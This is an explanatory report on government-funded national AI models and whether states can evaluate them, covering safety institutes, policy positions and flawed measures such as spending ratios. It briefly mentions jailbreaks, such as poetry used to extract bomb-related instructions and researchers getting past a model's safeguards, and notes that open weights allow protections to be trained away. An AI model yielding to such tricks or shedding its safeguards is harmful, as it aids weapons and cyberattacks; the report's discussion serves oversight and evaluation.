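# National AI Models and Governments' Capacity to Test Them

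## National models, government evaluators and what each does

A national model is an AI model that a government funds, commissions or backs to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. Politicians often call these sovereign models. Most are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In recent years, a smaller number of governments have set up AI safety institutes. The term covers any government body with technical staff that tests advanced AI or develops methods for testing it, whatever its official name.

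The first definition leaves some cases unclear. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that tracks such projects outside the United States and China, acknowledges that there is no consensus definition. The inclusion rules in its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) are a decent working test. A project needs a documented instrument (a law, a contract, a grant), a material public contribution in money, computing time or tax relief, and an explicit national purpose. If a model project has a published budget, the public share must be at least $250,000, a threshold CNAS set low to avoid excluding poorer countries. A minister's praise for a local start-up doesn't count, nor does a ministry's subscription to a commercial chatbot.

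### Two ways to get a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A developer who trains from scratch starts with weights that encode nothing and has to supply the text, chips and engineers. For the first stage of training South Korea's A.X K1, a consortium led by SK Telecom assembled about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) and ran between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Further training then shaped how the model answers.

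The cheaper way is to start from a base model, an existing model that another developer trains further. Usually this is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The further training uses more raw text, for example in the national language, or sample questions with good answers, or both. It changes the parameters somewhat, but most of the model's ability comes from the original. Meta's Llama is still the most common base. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 but are now becoming more common. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) records that Alibaba's Qwen now appears in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM is unusual because it is reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese model.

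About 40 percent of the model projects that CNAS tracks now start from scratch, a new high. All of those models lag far behind the frontier models, the most capable in the world at a given date. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

Whether a national model is built on an existing one or trained from scratch also affects testing. A model built on Llama keeps most of Llama's abilities, so what outsiders have learned by testing Llama also applies to it, except where the extra training changed something. A model trained from scratch has no earlier results to draw on, and it may well go untested unless its makers or their government test it.

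### Why governments pay for them

CNAS sorts the motives for building national models into security, economy, culture and autonomy, which overlap considerably. Security means keeping sensitive data at home and having capable tools for defence and intelligence. Governments also hope for investment, jobs and productivity. The cultural motive is largely about language. Several of these motives combine in Switzerland, where the Canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model the country had trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. The adapted model outperformed a version of Llama at this task, although Apertus is well below the frontier overall.

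Recent events have strengthened the motive of autonomy more than any other. A February 2026 piece in Lawfare (2026) described many countries as hedging against the possibility that Washington would restrict access or use dependence as leverage. By mid-June the American government had blocked access to Anthropic models that were good at finding software vulnerabilities. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that foreign governments worried less about what the models could do than about an American "kill switch". Asked by reporters about the decision, the German interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, spoke of an AI race and said that a country unable to help shape the technology could soon be among its victims, according to DPA's *Minister* (2026).

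Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible* cautions that domestic systems may fall short of foreign ones in performance, resilience and even security, which would weaken the security case for building them. Most projects also still depend on foreign technology, especially chips.

### What a government evaluator does

The phrase "AI safety testing" covers several quite different jobs, and an institute can be good at one and unable to do another.

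A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control. Testers need to find the most the model can do, so they put a lot of work into drawing out its abilities, which they call elicitation. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the international network of government evaluators, warns that without effective elicitation a tester may seriously misjudge a model, for instance by missing abilities that it doesn't display under default settings. A tester who does this badly will therefore tend to report that a model is safer than it is. Some of these evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have, such as a web search.

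Britain's institute did this kind of work on Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, the institute published an evaluation within a week, warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had been secure.

Testing safeguards is a different exercise, in which the tester assumes that the model may be able to provide dangerous information and tries to get past the protections meant to prevent it. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI had put fixes in place by the release. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good result on the other. A weak model may be harmless even without protections, but a strong model's safety depends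 on them. If the model is open-weight, anyone with some skill can try to remove its protections through further training.

Testing for quality or bias checks whether the model is accurate, writes decent Korean or Swahili, and treats groups of people fairly. This is the natural thing to test in a national model, since these models are often built to work well in a particular language. The CNAS entry on A.X K1, for example, lists South Korea's National Information Society Agency as both a grant agency and the "national benchmark evaluator" (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method). Good scores on these tests are not evidence either way about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

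Finally, an institute may write standards, which guide how others build, secure or test AI. It can do this without testing models itself. The American institute, housed in the standards agency NIST, does test models. But its charge from the commerce secretary in June 2025 was to develop guidelines and best practices and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

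An institute can publish standards, run language benchmarks and test whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, yet be unable to carry out a dangerous-capability evaluation. Testing refusals is perhaps a partial exception, because someone has to judge whether an answer the chatbot did give is dangerous or only sounds dangerous, and for weapons that takes a specialist.

The international guide covers only automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and only those that others have already built. It leaves out safeguard testing, tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks with tools, assessments that need domain experts, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. The guide states these limits and recommends automated tests as a baseline or a screen alongside human review. An institute could use it to find that a model had an alarming score on a public cybersecurity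 benchmark, but would need people and methods from outside the guide to find out what the score meant.

Evaluation capacity is everything a government needs to test AI models: staff, money, computing power, expertise, access and authority. A government can have some of these without the others. Britain's institute has staff who came from leading laboratories, and agreements under which OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share models before release, but it cannot impose a decision on any of them. The EU AI Office was given the task of enforcing the EU's AI Act, but CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* complained that more than 104 days after its launch in 2024 the office still had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist. The United States has begun a voluntary scheme that gives the federal government 30 days to assess new models before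 release. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, objects that this works only if the evaluators can recognise what makes a model dangerous.

### The institutes and their Network

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to TIME, they wanted governments to have the technical capacity to evaluate the safety of cutting-edge models. Other governments later founded new bodies or, like Singapore and the EU, gave the job to an existing organisation.

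At the next summit, on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which included an ambition to develop an international network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but did not become founding members. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that Kenya took the remaining place although it had not signed.

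Governments then began dropping the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and by June the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the Network's change of name as a new focus on the science of measurement.

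It is hard to say how much changed besides the names. At the launch in 2024, the members described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments and society understand the risks of advanced systems. The 2026 guidance is about supporting outside evaluators and "trusted adoption". NIST says CAISI's aims in the Network are to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The stated emphasis has shifted, but the British institute still tested Mythos for danger.

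Since changing its name, the Network has mostly published advice on methods. In February 2026 it published eight areas of agreement, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and attention to different languages and cultures, which are listed in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The first best-practice document, the guide to automated testing, followed in July at a meeting in Seoul. Members plan to cover AI agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

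A member gets these shared methods, a seat at the workshops and the chance to join joint testing exercises, but not the right to test any model. In the founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), members said only that their work "may include" joint tests and the sharing of results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate". Access still depends on the developer's consent or on a member's own law. Membership did not guarantee access to Mythos, for example. According to CEPA, the British institute was the only evaluator outside the United States to get access when Anthropic held the model back, which left the other eight members without it.

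Some governments outside the Network also have institutes or say they will create them. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as having set up institutes since the Network began, but some of these listings are better supported than others.

Germany has an AI security institute, but it is very new. The country's National Security Council decided on it in June 2026, and *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) points out that much of what will determine its usefulness is still undecided. The government at first had no access to Mythos, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Dependence on foreign companies can therefore be an argument for hiring testers as well as for building models. For now, the institute draws on two existing agencies, a cybersecurity agency and a network regulator, and has no regulatory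 powers of its own, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation.

It is less clear whether Israel has an institute that tests frontier models. FDD describes a national AI directorate with one track for making AI models safe to use and another for using AI to defend networks. The evidence for Brazil is even weaker, because CEBRI's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* is only a think tank's proposal for an advisory body. CEPA gives no detail on China's institute. India, which CEPA leaves out, announced an institute in January 2025 and is not a member of the Network either.

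A government can have national models, testers, both, or neither. South Korea has both. Kazakhstan has a national model but is neither a member of the Network nor on CEPA's list of newer institutes. It may not need its own testers, because its model may be too weak to help anyone do serious harm, or tests done elsewhere may be good enough. The questions are whether a state that pays for models also needs its own people to test them for danger, and whether governments have in fact built models faster than they have built the capacity to test them.

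## The main views on whether testing must keep pace with building

People disagree about who should test the models a government pays for, how early, and how much money testing should get compared with building. Few argue openly that the government should ignore the models' dangers. There are roughly five positions, which their supporters have mostly stated piecemeal. Ministers who promote national models seldom mention testing, and the people who run testing institutes talk mainly about private companies. Some steps in the arguments below are therefore reconstructions.

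### A state that builds must be able to test first

Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's institute as prime minister, summed up this view in an interview carried by The Indian Express: "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." He said assessing them was the job of democratic institutions.

The argument for outside testing is that a company that has spent heavily on a model and promised a release date wants the safety tests to go well. If its testers stop looking for dangerous abilities a little early, the company will overstate the model's safety without meaning to. Outside testers have no release date to meet. Britain's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including models from Anthropic and Google, which have their own safety teams.

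The next step in the argument treats a government that pays for a model as a kind of developer. This is a reconstruction, since Sunak spoke only of companies, but a natural one. A ministry that has announced a national champion and spent public money on it has much the same reasons as a company to hope for a good result, and it may also face an election. In South Korea, one agency both gives grants for the A.X K1 model and evaluates its benchmark scores.

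It follows that a state should have a testing body, separate from the ministry that pays for the model, before the model comes out. The order matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Supporters can also point to nuclear power, where the rule is to set up a regulator before building a reactor.

Most people who worry about testing have not gone so far as to demand that it come before building. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, told the same interviewers that how fast the technology is moving relative to governments keeps her up at night. Olivia Shen, who directs a technology programme at the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, thinks governments are falling further behind every day. Both want governments to catch up, but neither says building should wait until they do.

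Some developers accept part of the argument. In June 2026 Anthropic protested against an American order to withdraw two of its models. But its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process "grounded in technical facts". Such a process is of little use if only the developer can establish those facts.

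A practical difficulty is where to put the testers. Britain's institute is independent of the AI companies, but it sits under the technology secretary, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). If another country copied this arrangement and funded its national model through the same ministry, the government would still be judging its own work.

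### Build first and test in proportion

South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argued for urgency in a Facebook post at the end of September 2026, saying that countries without frontier AI could fall much further behind those that have it (Nam, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, has said that a country's AI capability is the central question for its national security and defence. On this view, a country that falls behind may never catch up, and will then depend on others for its weapons and cyber defences.

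The case for light testing rests on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. A criminal who can use a stronger model from elsewhere gains little from a weaker national one, so months of expert testing would mostly confirm that the national model is weak. Testing also takes engineers and chips away from building. On this view, a government should build now, run modest tests, and add more as its model gets closer to the frontier.

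This is the strongest form of the argument, and it too is partly a reconstruction. Bae's post was about frontier AI and the future of Korea's programme, and did not discuss safety testing. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, comes closer to weighing testing against building. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he criticised Britain's approach to regulation for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

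The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, doubts that AI poses catastrophic risks, and its note *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) criticizes the revival of that doctrine. The council traces the doctrine to a strategy of the big technology companies, which argue that only a handful of firms should hold the most advanced systems because they are dangerous. It says the claim that these systems are dangerous is far from a scientific consensus.

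Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, is similarly suspicious of the idea of a race. She told Nolan that the fear of being left behind suits the people who develop the technology. If the gap in capability is only a few percentage points, she doubts that closing it is worth the cost. Wachter may be right about who benefits from this fear, and the council may be right that talk of danger serves the big companies, but neither point would show how dangerous the models are or how much a country loses by lagging.

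The bigger problem for the build-first view is that it only holds while national models are weak. South Korea's project aims for at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading models. If a project like that succeeds, its model will be capable enough to worry about, and the reason for light testing will no longer apply. Someone also has to judge when a model is close enough to the frontier to need serious tests, which itself takes some skill at testing.

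### Fable as an argument for building

As evidence, builders now most often cite what happened to two Anthropic models in June 2026. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts. Its other models stayed available.

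The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

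In the last week of June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after nineteen days offline. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises.

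Politicians elsewhere responded within days. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that if others control the infrastructure, they can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. A European Commission spokesman said the episode reinforced Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models*.

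Sung Kim, the head of the start-up Upstage, told reporters in Seoul that countries which control the basic technology can curtail access at any time. Upstage is competing for government support to build a Korean national model, according to Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*, so he had an interest in making this argument, but officials make it too. At the end of August, Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, warned that controls could return at any time and that the country must keep building, according to Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, reported that fear of losing foreign models has also sped up Seoul's plans for its own cybersecurity model.

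The builders are right that Washington can still switch off, without warning, a model that its allies use. The episode is weaker evidence that a national model is the remedy, because people who lost Fable could still use Anthropic's other models. For most tasks, those were probably a better substitute than a national model far behind the frontier. A national model would matter much more if Washington cut off every American model at once, which it did not do. The French AI and Digital Council describes a suspension for non-US users, but Americans lost both models too, though some of them got access back sooner.

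Some of the people who cite Fable see these limits. Nam reports that Ha also wants a review of whether Korea's national project can narrow the gap with the frontier at all. A Korean newspaper column, The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026), treats building as only one of three lessons, alongside spreading work across models from several companies and countries, and becoming a supplier that others can't do without. Its example of such a supplier is the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips.

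Fable is also an argument for building, not against testing, so a government can agree with everything Philippe said and still insist on testing what it builds.

### Pool the testing or borrow it

Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said in April 2026 that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the British institute, which had just tested Anthropic's first Mythos model.

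One argument for sharing the work is that few people know both how to get the most out of a large model and how to recognize a dangerous answer about a pathogen. A small state would have to outbid laboratories and larger governments to hire them. A test also costs much the same however many governments use the result, and once one institute has tested a popular base model thoroughly, a second that repeats the work adds less. Since an attacker in one country can use a model from another, every government gains when someone tests well. On this view, most states should help fund a joint effort or rely on an institute they trust, and keep only enough staff at home to understand the results.

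Think tanks have made similar arguments about AI in general. Brookings argues that almost no country can control the whole chain from minerals and chips to applications. It recommends "managed interdependence", meaning alliances and a range of suppliers, and warns that sovereignty projects can duplicate each other at public expense. Chatham House considers it unrealistic for smaller countries to match American pay and suggests that they share research and training, perhaps with help from the EU AI Office. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

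All of these proposals are mainly about building or using AI. Applying them to dangerous-capability evaluation is reasonable, but it goes beyond their main focus. Kendall also offered only to share lessons, not to run tests for other countries, and a government that has learned those lessons still needs people to run the tests.

Borrowing another country's test results works best for widely used models. If a country trains its own model from scratch, it has no foreign results to borrow unless another country's institute agrees to test the model. The testing institute may also withhold some findings. Britain's institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Indian Express. There are good security reasons for this, but a government without access can't easily tell whether it has been told about the most serious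 findings.

Trust is a further problem. Stanford FSI describes a possible bargain in which Washington guarantees other countries access to frontier models in return for safety commitments. But it says many governments do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that commitments about catastrophic risks matter little in countries that put jobs and development first. Cyberattacks and biological threats have so far not been central to debates on AI sovereignty. This makes pooling less appealing, since governments are less likely to contribute to a common defence against dangers they consider remote.

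### Release the model openly and let outsiders test it

A government can also publish its model's weights so that outsiders can examine it. Anyone who downloads them can test the model without permission, for as long as they like, and can modify it to see how it behaves without its safeguards. If the developers also publish the training data, researchers can check what the model learned from. Capable researchers are far more numerous outside any government institute than inside it, and academics have a strong motive to publish what they find.

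Outside researchers regularly find dangerous gaps in leading companies' models, even with limited access. The Indian Express, for example, mentions academics in Italy who used poetry to trick a model into giving bomb-related instructions. Researchers should be able to find more if they have the weights. A government that publishes everything could then say, without hiring any testers, that it has met its duty to have the model tested.

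The French AI and Digital Council supports much of this. It objects to the trend against open-source AI partly because closed models are harder to audit independently. Chatham House describes Switzerland's Apertus as a fully open public model designed to be as easy as possible to audit. Both sources support the claim that openness makes outside audits possible, but the whole view depends on the stronger claim that those audits are enough, which is this report's reconstruction.

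It is also the easiest step to doubt, because permission to test a model doesn't mean that anyone will. Researchers may prefer famous models, and those who do study a national model may check its grammar or biases and skip the weapons questions. Their scrutiny also comes after the release, when a bad result is no longer much use. People who think a state must test first find that objection decisive. Defenders of openness can answer that a model behind the frontier does little damage even if someone removes its protections, but then they are relying on the same claim as people who would build first.

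### Put the money into testing

The last view is that most states would gain more independence by paying for good testers than by paying for a model. This is largely a reconstruction, and the closest published text is Tran (2026), *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of writing on AI sovereignty. Governments increasingly cite domestic models, public computing and local cloud services as proof of sovereignty. Tran replies that judging sovereignty also requires knowing whether a ministry can evaluate a system's performance independently of the supplier, and points out that a regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. Tran does not say that governments should fund testers instead of models.

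Some argue that governments should prioritize testing over building a national model. In most countries, hospitals, banks and ministries will keep using foreign models even if a national one exists, because the foreign ones are better. A national model gives the government control over one system, which may be out of date within a year. A team of testers can examine any model the country is considering, wherever it comes from, and much of the team's skill carries over to the next model. If testing also costs far less than training, it is the better purchase for most states.

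In the Fable case, the American government thought the bypass was a danger to national security, and Anthropic thought it was minor. A government without its own testers had little basis for judging who was right about a product its citizens had been using the day before. The American government had testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who have since examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

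A government that can test a model can still lose access to it. Britain's institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Testers also depend on developers for early access. After the standoff, Anthropic promised the American government expanded early access, while the European Union had needed weeks of negotiation to gain access to Mythos.

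Building and testing may also be less of an either/or choice than this view implies. The French AI and Digital Council complains that France has very few jobs designing or evaluating frontier AI models. Chatham House thinks doing some frontier research helps a middle power understand the risks. If most good testers have trained large models, a country that doesn't build them may have no good testers to hire.

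### Where the views part

The disagreement turns mostly on five questions of fact.

Models cost more to build than to test, so a government that spends more on building is not necessarily neglecting testing. A better measure of the gap between the two is whether governments with a national model also have a body able to run dangerous-capability evaluations. If most do, the people who want testing to come first already have much of what they ask for.

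The case for building first depends on whether national models are dangerous, and the case for open release partly depends on this too. A single national model that gave serious help with a weapon would damage both cases. Tests that found no danger would support them only if the testers had tried hard to find it.

If a small state, say one with five million people, can hire a dozen specialists who do credible work, paying for testers looks like a bargain. Otherwise, it can get serious tests only by pooling testers with other countries or borrowing theirs.

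A government that relies on foreign testers needs them to be willing to test its model, report unwelcome findings, and continue if relations worsen. Kendall's offer to share lessons does not settle whether they would do any of this.

To judge whether outsiders test enough, one can check whether anyone independent has tested for weapons or cyber abilities in the national models that governments have already released openly.

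Sunak's principle that no developer should judge its own work is different, because no finding about particular models would settle it. Someone who accepts it will want an independent tester even for a model that turns out to be harmless, since before the independent test only the developer has said that the model is harmless.

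## How to compare testing capacity with model-building spending

A government's spending on models is fairly easy to find because ministers often announce it. Its capacity to test them is harder to measure, since testing costs less, attracts less attention and sometimes produces results that governments keep secret. Most published measures cover only building or only testing, and all of them can mislead.

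### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

The Sovereign AI Index is the most detailed public record of building. CNAS counts three kinds of project in it: infrastructure (data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give researchers computing time), models, and collections of training data. To be counted, infrastructure projects with a published budget need at least $2 million of public money, compared with $250,000 for models and data. CNAS leaves out the United States and China, as well as laws and governance schemes that involve no investment in technology. The Index therefore measures only building, and a government could open a large testing institute without adding to its total in the Index.

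In January 2023 the Index had one project. By mid-2026 it had 184, in 67 countries (about one in three) and the European Union, according to CNAS. The 16 governments with projects in 2023 were mostly those of wealthy countries, but most of the ten countries that joined in the first half of 2026, including Nepal, Ghana and Paraguay, have low or middle incomes.

Measuring from January 2023 exaggerates the growth. CNAS counts only projects that governments announced or started after the beginning of December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, so the January 2023 total was bound to be tiny. The number of new projects in each half-year is a better guide. It fell from 51 in the second half of 2025 to 41 in the first half of 2026, but that one year still accounts for half of all the projects.

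The Index can include a project as soon as a government announces it, and the formal document behind it can be a memorandum of understanding. CNAS warns that such projects may face long delays or never be completed.

The bigger problem for a comparison with testing is that most of the projects are not models. CNAS reports that infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the total, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. Infrastructure made up 80 percent of the new projects in early 2026. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), by one of the Index's creators, counts 50 language-model projects among the 139 in the Index as of January 2026. By June there were about 63 model projects among the 184. The recent surge is therefore largely in data centres, and a country that has only a data centre has no model of its own to test.

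### How many of the builders have testers

The Network of government evaluators had the same ten members after the Seoul meeting in July 2026 as at its launch in 2024 (UK AISI, 2026). A comparison with the Index excludes the United States, which CNAS omits, and the EU, which CNAS counts separately from the 67 countries with projects. At least five of the other eight members have projects in the Index. If all eight do, they make up 12 percent of the 67 countries.

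A country can also have an institute without being a member. Germany and India have announced one each, which raises the count to ten. Counting Brazil and Israel, where the evidence is weak, would bring it to twelve at most, or 18 percent.

The EU also complicates the count. CNAS lists EU member states individually, so Greece and Bulgaria, which each have a national model, count as builders. Neither belongs to the Network in its own right, but the EU AI Office covers both. Crediting every member state with that office would raise the share well above 18 percent. That credit is justified only if the office would in practice test a Greek model for danger.

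The 67 countries are also too large a group to compare with the testers, because some of them have only a data centre or a collection of text. Several countries have two or more of the 63 or so model projects, so the number of countries with a national model must be well below 67, and the share of them with a tester is probably higher. Testers also seem to be more common among the ambitious builders. CNAS names India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan as examples of the few places with working programmes in computing, models and data, and three of those four have at least announced an institute. By contrast, 40 percent of the countries in the Index back a single project.

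These counts support the claim that most governments in the Index have no testing institute of their own. A headline comparing 184 projects with ten testers would be misleading, because one institute can test many models and most of the projects are not models.

### An assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (dated November 2026) comes closer to measuring testing itself. It assesses how prepared 24 countries are to deal with the risks of advanced AI. Thirteen have high incomes, eight have upper-middle incomes, and the other three are Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The 24 include the United States and China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the Gulf, and Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam in East Asia.

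The researchers used only public evidence, up to the end of August 2026. They answered 130 narrow yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute. They used the answers to grade the country on 22 broader indicators as S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest. For each indicator, they checked the conditions for an S first, then an A, and so on down, and gave the country the first grade it qualified for, rather than adding up points. They describe an S or an A as "relatively stable arrangements".

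One indicator covers system evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses). A country gets an S if it has published red-team results for specific models, published results for whole systems or AI agents, and some arrangement for assessing models before release. It gets an A if it has both kinds of published results but no such arrangement. It can also get an A without red-team results if it has the other two and official guidance on testing methods. A country with only red-team results gets a B, and one with only official guidance gets a C.

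Fewer than 40 percent of the 24 countries, or nine at most, got an S or an A on this indicator, compared with 16 on setting standards. The conference found that 11 countries had stable arrangements for safety research, six for reporting incidents, and five for controlling how AI is deployed. High-income countries did better overall. The written findings compare income groups, not individual countries, so they don't show whether the Gulf or East Asian countries got an S or an A on this indicator.

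The gap between standards and red-teaming comes partly from the grading rules. A country can get an A for standards without running a model, by adopting an international standard word for word, taking part in the international committee on AI standards and publishing a work plan. An A for red-teaming usually requires people who have tested something. The gap shows that governments have done more of the easier work, but the two percentages don't measure progress on the same scale.

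A more serious problem is that the red-teaming indicator does not measure government testing separately. It counts results from any "domestic institutions", and the researchers looked for them in companies' own documentation as well as in safety institutes' reports. A country whose leading AI company publishes good test results could get an A even if its government employed no testers. The rules also don't require tests for dangerous capabilities, so attempts to make a chatbot produce insults would count in the same way as attempts to get help with a pathogen.

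Secrecy causes errors in the other direction, because private work earns no credit here. Britain's institute, for example, keeps much of its research private. The conference accepts that a country may have the arrangement even if no evidence of it was found. On balance, the figure of under 40 percent probably overstates governments' own capacity for dangerous-capability evaluation, because companies often publish tests and few governments are likely to have strong testing teams that nobody knows about.

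The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The writing group came from Chinese institutions, and contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Chinese researchers therefore graded China along with everyone else. Zeng's institute also maintains a public safety benchmark, and such benchmarks help a country's grade. This is a reason for caution about China's results, but it matters less for the overall pattern. The conference published its rules in enough detail for others to check the grades.

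The conference also warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking, and it gives no country an overall score. It chose the 24 countries partly because they had enough public information available, and it doesn't extend the findings to others. Countries that publish little are probably less prepared on average, so the world may well be less prepared than this sample.

### What the broader AI indexes leave out

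Officials can also point to the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. It scores 195 governments on 69 indicators covering policy, governance, infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and resilience. In the 2025 edition, China ranked sixth, Singapore seventh, South Korea eighth and Japan fourteenth (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*). Saudi Arabia ranked first in the Middle East and North Africa (Arab News, 2025, *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services*).

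Arab News describes the index as a measure of governments' ability to deploy AI and use it in public policy. A government can do this very well without being able to test a model for danger. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that four countries scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity: Egypt, Britain, Serbia and Australia. The score doesn't reflect differences in their testing capacity, since Britain has one of the world's best-known testing institutes, while Egypt and Serbia are not members of the Network.

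Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) publishes a yearly survey of AI. The policy chapter of its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers national strategies, sovereignty, lawmaking and public investment, but has no section on government testing bodies. The chapter's map of strategies shows what governments have published, which Stanford HAI says should be read as intent, not progress.

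Stanford's data are more useful for checking claims about building because they include existing state-backed supercomputers and leave out planned ones. By 2025 Europe and Central Asia had 44, up from three in 2018, while the Middle East and North Africa had three. But in CNAS's figures, the Middle East and East Asia together account for more than 80 percent of disclosed investment in sovereign AI. Part of the difference is that a few machines can be very large. CNAS's totals also mix roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because its sources don't consistently separate them, so a region can lead the world in disclosed investment before it has finished building much.

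### The spending ratio

The spending ratio is a state's yearly spending on building AI models divided by its yearly spending on testing them. Its advantage over a comparison of raw budgets is that exchange rates don't affect it, because both amounts are in the same currency. It is easy to get wrong in other ways, though.

Suppose a country announces a model-building programme of 5 billion over five years and has a testing institute that costs 10 million a year. The programme costs 1 billion a year, so the correct ratio is 100. Dividing the full 5 billion by 10 million gives 500, which is wrong because it compares five years of building with one year of testing.

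Even 100 is right only if the whole 5 billion is public money for models. If four-fifths of it is for data centres that will mostly serve hospitals, banks and universities, 200 million a year is left for models. If a telecoms company is paying half of that, the state's share is 100 million. The institute may also spend only 2 million a year on testing models and the rest of its budget on standards and conferences.

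| What the calculation includes | Building | Testing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme against one year of testing | 5 billion | 10 million | 500 |
| Both per year | 1 billion | 10 million | 100 |
| Data centres removed | 200 million | 10 million | 20 |
| Company's money removed | 100 million | 10 million | 10 |
| Only the institute's work on testing models | 100 million | 2 million | 50 |

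Every line describes the same country. A critic could quote 500 and a minister 10, and both would be using real budget figures.

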